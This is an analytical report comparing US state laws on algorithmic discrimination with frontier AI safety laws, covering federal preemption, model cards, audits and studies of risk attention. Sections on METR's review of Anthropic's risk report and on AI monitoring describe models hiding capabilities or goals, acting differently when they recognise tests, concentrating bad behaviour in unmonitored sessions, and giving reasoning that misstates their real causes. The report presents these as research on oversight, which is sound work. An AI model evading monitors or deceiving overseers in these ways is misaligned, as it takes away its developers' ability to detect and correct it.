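Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services. Businesses using these systems had to run a risk management program, write impact assessments, tell people about the AI's role in a decision and give them a way to challenge it. Developers had to tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the 2024 law's design to the EU's AI Act.

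Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but complained of its "complex compliance regime" and asked lawmakers to simplify it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In January 2025, a state task force reported agreement only on minor changes. According to Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, the task force's members still disagreed about how much an AI system had to influence a decision before the law applied, and about what reasonable care meant. Lawmakers failed to settle these disagreements in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they only postponed the start date to the end of June 2026.

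Then xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued in federal court to block the law. The attorney general joined xAI in asking for a pause, and the court ordered him not to enforce the law until it had ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and that violations up to 14 days after the ruling are exempt.

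### What the replacement keeps

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed both houses by large majorities. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws and told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time with the first.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It keeps notice, explanation, correction and human review. If the woman who wanted a car loan lived in Denver, her bank would have to tell her beforehand that it would use software to help make the decision. If the bank refused her, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. She could correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, which federal credit law doesn't let her do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn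 the decision, and can't simply defer to the software.

But the bank has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't sue under Colorado's new law because only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give the bank 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The law does cover more decisions than New York City's. An employer that gives a software score a fifth of the weight could avoid the city's bias audit, but it would probably have to notify applicants in Colorado, where the law covers any more-than-minimal factor that affects the outcome.

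Goodwin compares the new law to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Credit law therefore served as a model for AI law, or at least resembles it closely, but the new law, like credit law, concerns individual decisions. The duties that Colorado dropped were the ones most like frontier rules, because they required precautions before anyone was harmed. They included the only part of the law that would have made a business look for disparities between groups.

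Goodwin expects some of that work to continue anyway. Discrimination is still illegal under other state laws, and SB 26-189 divides liability between the developer and the user according to fault. It also voids contracts that shift this liability. A developer that might have to pay for its share of the harm has a reason to test its software, but New York's experience suggests it may also have a reason not to record a bad result.

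### Three state laws on frontier models

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026, and in June it was awaiting the governor's signature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

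California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to release a report with each new frontier model. Illinois also requires outside audits. Large developers must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, to the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

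The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act give individuals no right to an explanation or a review. These bills also had different sponsors from AB 1018, California's main bill on automated decisions. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018. AB 1018 would give people notice and the chance to opt out, request corrections and appeal. In 2025, the legislature passed SB 53 but not AB 1018, so California didn't need a broad law on individual decisions before passing a frontier law.

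The attorneys general of Colorado, California and New York all enforce consumer laws, so their role is weak evidence about whether safeguards for individual decisions transfer to catastrophic risk. The offices that handle frontier developers' information are better evidence. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no role in credit or hiring. New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which reminded lenders that state law still covers disparate impact. This is the closest example in the three laws of an institution moving from individual decisions to catastrophic risk. But the department also supervises banks' cybersecurity and insurers' solvency, and either task could explain the choice. The evidence would be stronger if the department's fair-lending examiners now worked in the AI office.

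The order in which states acted is also inconclusive. Illinois passed a law on AI in hiring before its frontier bill, and New York City's audit law came before the RAISE Act. But Colorado, which had the most ambitious discrimination law, isn't among the three states that acted on frontier AI. Those three, California, New York and Illinois, are all large states with Democratic majorities, and they might have regulated both subjects in any order.

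### Looking for borrowed rules

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a May 2025 hearing on both subjects, is a likely place to look for signs that frontier laws borrowed from credit or hiring rules. It lists companies that began auditing hiring tools after New York City passed its law, but it doesn't propose using them for outside tests of frontier models. Its discussion of those tests instead quotes the AI developer Anthropic, which compares them to tests of food, medicine, cars and aircraft.

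The paper also summarizes the draft report of an expert group that Newsom set up after he vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 frontier bill. The experts recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation, most of which reappear in SB 53. The experts' main historical cases were the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, rather than credit or hiring.

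The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 1047 used it, and the later state laws kept it. The frontier laws' safety frameworks resemble Colorado's risk management programs, but the idea probably came from the developers. Anthropic published its own framework in September 2023, eight months before Colorado passed its first AI law.

The same committee studied both subjects, and its staff may have learned from one how to write about the other, even if the documents don't show it. That transfer would be real but modest, and the paper itself treats the two technologies mostly in separate chapters.

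Newsom used an idea from laws on individual decisions to argue against a frontier AI bill. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings, helped make important decisions or handled sensitive data. Those criteria suit systems that assess loan or job applications better than a model that could help anyone design a pathogen. Newsom also had other objections, and he signed SB 53 a year later, so that argument at most delayed a frontier law.

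### Whether discrimination bills provoked a backlash

In February 2025, Ball warned that more than a dozen states were considering or implementing laws against algorithmic discrimination, and listed ten with bills much like Colorado's. Parts of Virginia's bill used almost the same words as the EU's AI Act. Ball suspected that the Future of Privacy Forum, which ran a working group for state lawmakers, had helped coordinate the bills, although the group denied it. He based his cost estimate on a European study, which put the cost of the AI Act at 5% to 15% of a company's AI spending in normal cases and 17% at most. The study is older than ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide to American costs.

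Others have since argued that these broad and expensive discrimination bills made companies and Republicans want federal preemption, which then threatened frontier laws too. Ball, by contrast, predicted that preemption would become harder if the bills passed, because members of Congress would be reluctant to take power from their own states. His prediction was not well tested, since few of the bills passed in the form he feared. Virginia's governor vetoed his state's version, and Texas narrowed its own to intentional discrimination.

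The first big attempt at federal preemption fits the backlash claim. In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it would have blocked enforcement of both Colorado's law and any state frontier AI law.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The only example it named was Colorado's law, and it argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could make AI models give false answers to avoid unequal results. The order covered other state AI laws too, and a draft leaked in November had criticized SB 53. It therefore threatened frontier AI laws, but New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 the following spring.

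Frontier AI bills had also drawn opposition of their own. Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes a late-2025 conference where many of the people discussing preemption had been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, chose Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act. Some of the industry would have wanted preemption even if no state had passed a law on hiring or credit.

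Laws on present harms arguably also protected frontier laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, after opposition from groups with very different concerns. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, wanted to preserve state protections for children and musicians. Defenders of these protections helped save the states' power to pass frontier laws, whether or not they cared about catastrophic risk. Arbel and colleagues predicted this kind of coalition-building, though the decisive issues seem to have been children and copyright-like protections rather than explanations or bias audits.

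### Which state laws Congress would displace

Leicht describes a "grand bargain" that people at the conference were discussing. Those worried about catastrophic risk would get federal rules for frontier models, and those who wanted faster development would get broad preemption of state laws, including laws like Colorado's. Leicht favored the deal and thought most people there would accept it.

The first bipartisan draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), proposed in June 2026 to bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Jay Obernolte is a Republican from California and Trahan a Democrat from Massachusetts. The draft defines development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how anyone offers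 or uses an AI system and apply general laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data (AB 2013) and part of another on marking AI-made content (SB 942). Colorado's notice requirements would survive because they concern how AI is used, and so would New York City's bias audits.

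The boundary between development and use is less clear for companies that build decision tools. The clause covers every AI model, however small. If a state ordered a company to retrain its hiring model to remove bias before release, the state would arguably be regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws don't separate development from use.

In return, Congress would itself impose similar duties on frontier developers. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire federally licensed auditors every six months. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules. The audit requirement and the preemption would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

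People from both parties objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but said the draft didn't do enough to justify overriding the states. Both groups campaign on AI safety, but the draft's frontier rules weren't enough to win their support.

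In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law, according to Capitol Releases, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

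Senators were negotiating a separate bill that would go further. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Colorado had dropped a duty of care over discrimination four months earlier, but the idea comes from ordinary negligence law and long predates both proposals.

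The four proposals would displace different state laws.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | State laws left in place | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years (five in a later version) | Laws that make it easier to build or use AI | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, AB 2013 and part of SB 942, for three years | Laws on the use of AI, including Colorado's, and general laws | Frontier rules revised as the FRONTIER Act |
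| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Fewer than the June draft, with state frontier rules the main target | More than the June draft | Not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | "State AI laws", with no list or text published | Not settled | Not enacted |

Both chambers of Congress moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Republican, was negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the committee's lead Democrat, publicly raised concerns about the talks (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz told reporters that the committee couldn't vote before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

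Cruz had already canceled a committee vote planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. This is the clearest case in the sequence of a committee chair diverting time from catastrophic risk to a present harm, but nothing suggests that a bill on credit or hiring would also have led him to cancel the vote.

As of early December 2026, states could therefore still regulate both subjects. SB 53 has applied since January. The RAISE Act and Colorado's new law are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although xAI signaled in May that it would ask the court to block the new Colorado law too.

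### Other causes of the same events

Colorado's law may not have caused the push for preemption, even though it came first. Donald Trump won the 2024 election in between. He revoked Biden's AI order as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, before most of the bills on Ball's list had reached a vote. The California committee's paper attributes the shift against AI regulation to his return. His administration also withdrew disparate-impact rules in lending that were unrelated to new AI laws, so it would probably have opposed Colorado's law even if no other state had copied it.

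Colorado's retreat also had several causes, any one of which might have been enough to force a rewrite. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the first law, long before the executive order. Businesses lobbied against the law for two years, and xAI's lawsuit then halted enforcement weeks before it was due to take effect.

More capable models changed what Congress wanted. The 2025 moratorium would have displaced state laws without setting federal safety rules. By the autumn of 2026, senators were considering a power to block a model's release. The June draft would have displaced state frontier laws but left discrimination laws like Colorado's in place, which suggests that anger at discrimination bills was no longer driving preemption. One explanation is that the sponsors wanted a single national rule for frontier developers. Another is that Democrats would not give up civil rights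 protections, which made the frontier laws easier to concede.

Records of the negotiations could help distinguish between these explanations, especially if they showed lawmakers asking for preemption because of a particular state law. Votes could also help, because if Ball was right, members of Congress from states with discrimination laws should be less willing to support preemption than similar members from other states. The Senate's vote on the moratorium can't be used to test this, because 99 of the 100 senators voted the same way.

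## Tools, staff and research shared between bias work and frontier safety

Tools and people can move between bias work and frontier safety even when the laws stay separate. Citations, shared datasets and careers that span both can show where this has happened.

### From model cards to system cards

The best-documented case is the model card, a short report about an AI model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), the fairness researchers Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed that developers publish one with every model they release. The card covers what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it may fail, with separate results for different groups of people. A sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs showed that, when the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single average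 would have hidden this difference.

OpenAI's "system cards" for the image generator DALL·E 2 (2022) and for GPT-4 (2023) credit model cards as an inspiration. A system card covers the filters, usage rules and monitoring around a model as well as the model itself. GPT-4's card reports both stereotyped output and whether the model could help people obtain dangerous chemicals. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this.

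The developer still publishes intended uses, test results and known limits when it releases a model. But system cards for frontier models can now exceed 100 pages, and comparisons between groups take up a small part of them. Model cards report a model's average error rate, while tests for dangerous capabilities measure the best the model can do. If a model gives a working recipe for a pathogen in one attempt out of 50, its average success rate is 2%, but someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting one.

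The model card format therefore carried over to frontier safety, but the dangerous-capability tests came from elsewhere. No law on credit or hiring required model cards, so they are evidence that fairness research helped frontier safety, not that legal safeguards did. Developers might also have found a similar format without model cards. Gebru's related proposal, "datasheets" that describe training data, was based on an idea from the electronics industry.

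### Bias audits and frontier reviews

Bias auditors and frontier evaluators both check a company's claims about its software, but there is little sign that one profession grew out of the other. METR, for example, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate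 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR has had more access in other reviews. For a 2025 pilot, it read unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence, and both organizations revised their documents as a result. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part.

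Giving outside evaluators more access can leave the public less able to check their findings. METR drew on extensive nonpublic data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But in the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers.

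| Point of comparison | New York bias audit | METR's October review | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, for covered employers | None | None |
| Material | Applicants' results, sometimes pooled or invented | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive nonpublic data |
| Standard | A fixed formula without a pass mark | The reviewers' judgment of Anthropic's argument | The evaluators' judgment of the evidence |
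| Publication | The employer must post a summary | Anthropic could veto or redact but did neither | Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence |

Both fields try to keep evaluators independent. New York's rules exclude auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published a month earlier, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke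 any authority METR has over it. New York's auditors have no authority over employers, but the city can fine an employer that skips the audit.

Anthropic has since loosened its control. It gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for InternetUA that under the new terms Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. The precedent it acknowledges is therefore bank supervision, the tradition behind the model-risk guidance SR 11-7, rather than fair-lending audits.

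### What a hiring auditor could have added

Part of METR's October task would have suited someone who audits hiring tools. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company uses automated monitors to check how its models behave internally, and it evaluates those monitors. Suppose it planted 100 examples of bad behavior and a monitor caught 90. An auditor would point out that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%, and would ask whether the planted examples resembled real ones. An auditor with access to the internal version of the report might also have noticed that it made the monitoring look weaker than the public version did.

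Bias researchers' experience with missing data would also help. If monitors read 9,500 of 10,000 work sessions and find bad behavior in two, the rate among the sessions they read is 0.02%. If every unread session was also bad, the overall rate would be about 5%. Researchers made the same worst-case calculation for applicants whose sex or race wasn't recorded. But a misaligned model might choose the unread sessions for its worst behavior, whereas an applicant who leaves a form blank isn't trying to distort the audit. The usual assumption that missing cases resemble the others would then fail.

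The rest of the task had much less in common with hiring audits. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong capabilities they could conceal, and that its training methods were unlikely to have produced hidden goals. It listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than it believed. Comparing selection rates can't settle such questions. METR's main conclusion depended on what the models were capable of, which a hiring auditor without other training couldn't have judged.

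A few people bring experience from bias research to frontier safety. Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, studied bias in language models while at OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that she wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. New York's auditors applied even a one-line formula inconsistently, which supports her point about repeatable tests. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work.

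### Explanations for applicants and evidence about models

Lenders explain decisions by telling applicants which facts counted against them. Frontier developers instead need to know whether a model is doing what it should. To find out, interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes internally. Developers also read the reasoning that many models write out while working on a problem.

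SHAP, which lenders use to rank the reasons for a credit decision, changes the facts in an application and measures how the score responds. An interpretability researcher looks for an internal pattern that represents a concept, removes it and checks whether the model behaves differently. Both methods test causes by changing them, but so does most experimental science. Much of the interpretability work at frontier developers grew out of studies of image-recognition networks, which were unrelated to credit notices.

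Bias research and safety research have shared test data. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested models' visible reasoning with BBQ, a set of questions that other researchers had written to detect social bias. A question might ask which of two men, one Black and one white, had committed a crime. The team added a weak clue that pointed to one man, and in a second version made it point to the other. A model that relied on the clue should have changed its answer. But models sometimes accused the same man in both versions, gave different reasons each time and never mentioned race. A test for bias helped show safety researchers that they can't assume a model's visible reasoning explains its answer.

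Methods have also moved from safety research to bias work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models to screen job applicants. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' visible reasoning didn't reveal this bias. The researchers then found internal patterns linked to race and gender and neutralized them, which reduced the gap to below 2.5% in every case. This interpretability method is a possible tool for hiring law, but a rejected applicant would still need someone to translate the result into reasons she could use.

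Safety teams increasingly rely on automated monitoring. Typically, one AI system reads another's actions and reasoning text so that it can stop harmful behavior (UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that this evidence is weakening and that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do.

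An unreliable explanation is easier to catch in lending than in frontier AI. If the stated reason for a low credit score is high debt, a bank can rerun the application with lower debts and see whether the score changes. A developer can't so easily repeat a task in which a model took thousands of actions on live systems, and the model may behave differently if it detects that the repetition is a test.

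### Staff and budgets of the safety bodies

The UK set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and recruited many of its senior researchers from AI companies and universities, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Britain's equality regulator, which enforces discrimination law across the economy, had about £17 million. The data-protection regulator gets most of its money from fees that organizations pay for handling personal data, so it doesn't compete with the institute for funding.

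In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of an institution separating bias work from frontier safety. The institute kept testing frontier models before their release, which suggests that bias work is not essential to frontier testing.

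There is better evidence from the United States of staff moving between the fields. Elham Tabassi led work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a risk management framework that lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. In 2024, she became chief technology officer of NIST's new AI Safety Institute. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from frontier safety instead, having founded the Alignment Research Center. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million that year, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

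Both fields faced cuts in 2025. NIST dismissed more than 70 recently hired employees. The CFPB, which is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, tried to lay off nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff until courts stepped in. *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the goals it set for the AI Safety Institute's outside partners. The new administration was hostile to parts of both fields, and neither gained from the other's losses.

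The EU AI Office is the most direct example of shared staff. The European Commission built it in 2024 around people who already worked on AI policy, including Kilian Gross, whose unit had handled the AI Act and its rules for hiring and credit tools. By 2025, the office had more than 125 staff, including newly recruited technical specialists. The data-protection and equality bodies, which national governments fund, kept their separate roles. The expertise the Commission reused was in writing product rules for many kinds of AI, not in handling complaints from rejected applicants.

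### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either topic, by 20,690 authors. Based on keywords, 44.6% of these papers were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

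The main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one field, which was 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Based on the separate figures for each field, about 47 of every 100 collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 collaborations would have stayed within one field.

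But the method exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the papers they wrote, including joint papers. Two people who share a safety paper both become more likely to count as safety researchers, so their collaboration is more likely to count as staying within one field. Someone who wrote only safety papers could never have been a co-author with someone who wrote only ethics papers. The study shuffles the labels at random to test for chance, but this doesn't correct the problem. A fairer test would label each author from their other papers before counting a joint one.

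Half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, which also makes the fields look less isolated than the headline figure does. But a paper can be counted as mixed because of a stray keyword, so some of these authors may have done little work in the second field. The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where much frontier safety research appears.

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the authors' field labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect everyone, whatever their subject. This weakens Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach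 each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Some people have worked on both bias and frontier safety. Deborah Raji, a co-author of the model cards paper who has also audited facial recognition for bias, helped write the first International AI Safety Report in 2025. So did Hoda Heidari and Arvind Narayanan, who have published widely on fairness. Roytburg and Miller criticize that report for largely neglecting bias and fairness, although it has a section on bias. Charlotte Stix, a listed contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, once coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics. She later urged researchers in the two fields to cooperate, and now works at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception.

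## Studies of whether one AI risk crowds out attention to another

Bias researchers and safety researchers mostly work separately, but they may still compete for public attention, legislators' time and donors' money. Most studies of this competition test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether concern about present harms distracts people from extinction risk.

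### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read only about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The immediate risks included discrimination and misinformation, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

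Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised the capability rating for existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen.

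| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
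| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a large change. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect.

Only one of the seven ratings fell, and the third study did not replicate that fall. Based on the third study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45, the true change in that rating was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, but the study could have missed a small one.

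Unlike a committee chair with one free date for a hearing, the participants also didn't have to choose between risks. They rated each risk separately, right after reading, and could raise one rating without lowering another.

### The comparison that would test the reverse claim

If present harms crowd out catastrophic risk, people who read only about immediate risks should have rated existential risks lower than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi chart the ratings of all four groups in the third study but don't estimate this effect in their article. Another researcher could calculate it from their published data. Judging by the third study's margins of error, the comparison would usually detect a change of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale but usually miss one of 0.2.

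In the article's statistical analysis of which answers went together, answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks formed two separate groups. People seem to treat these risks as different subjects, so concern about one may neither reduce nor increase concern about the other.

Even a clear result would apply to headlines, not laws. A bank can send thousands of credit notices without any news coverage of AI, and a safeguard that gets no coverage is very unlikely to distract the public from other AI risks.

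### What happened to attention in 2023

Interest in extinction risk rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers and executives issued public warnings. Afterwards, people searched Google for critics of present-day AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, at least as often as before, and such critics gained Twitter followers at least as quickly.

A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022 gives mixed results. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's group, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

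Policy that autumn was also mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the UK's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organizers said other international and national processes were better suited to discussing bias.

These indicators are weak. ChatGPT had made people more curious about all AI topics, which could hide a diversion of attention, and follower counts are a poor measure of influence. The surge in interest also started from almost nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the main events of 2023, so the topic could have diverted little attention from present harms.

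Newer media data compare outlets rather than tracking attention over time. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), American outlets' coverage of discrimination and of malicious use varies with their political leaning, and right-leaning outlets emphasize AI with dangerous capabilities more. If people who read about biased hiring follow different outlets from those who read about catastrophe, the two subjects compete less for the same readers. But these differences between outlets don't show that one subject displaced the other in any of them.

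### The finite pool of worry

Many claims of diversion are based on a psychological theory called the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. Researchers proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, as the theory predicts.

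*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the pandemic crowded out concern about climate change. It surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Their view of how serious climate change was had not changed significantly on three of the four measures, and had fallen by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale on the fourth. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

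The topics people discussed changed much more. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, so the fall was not simply due to covid tweets increasing the total.

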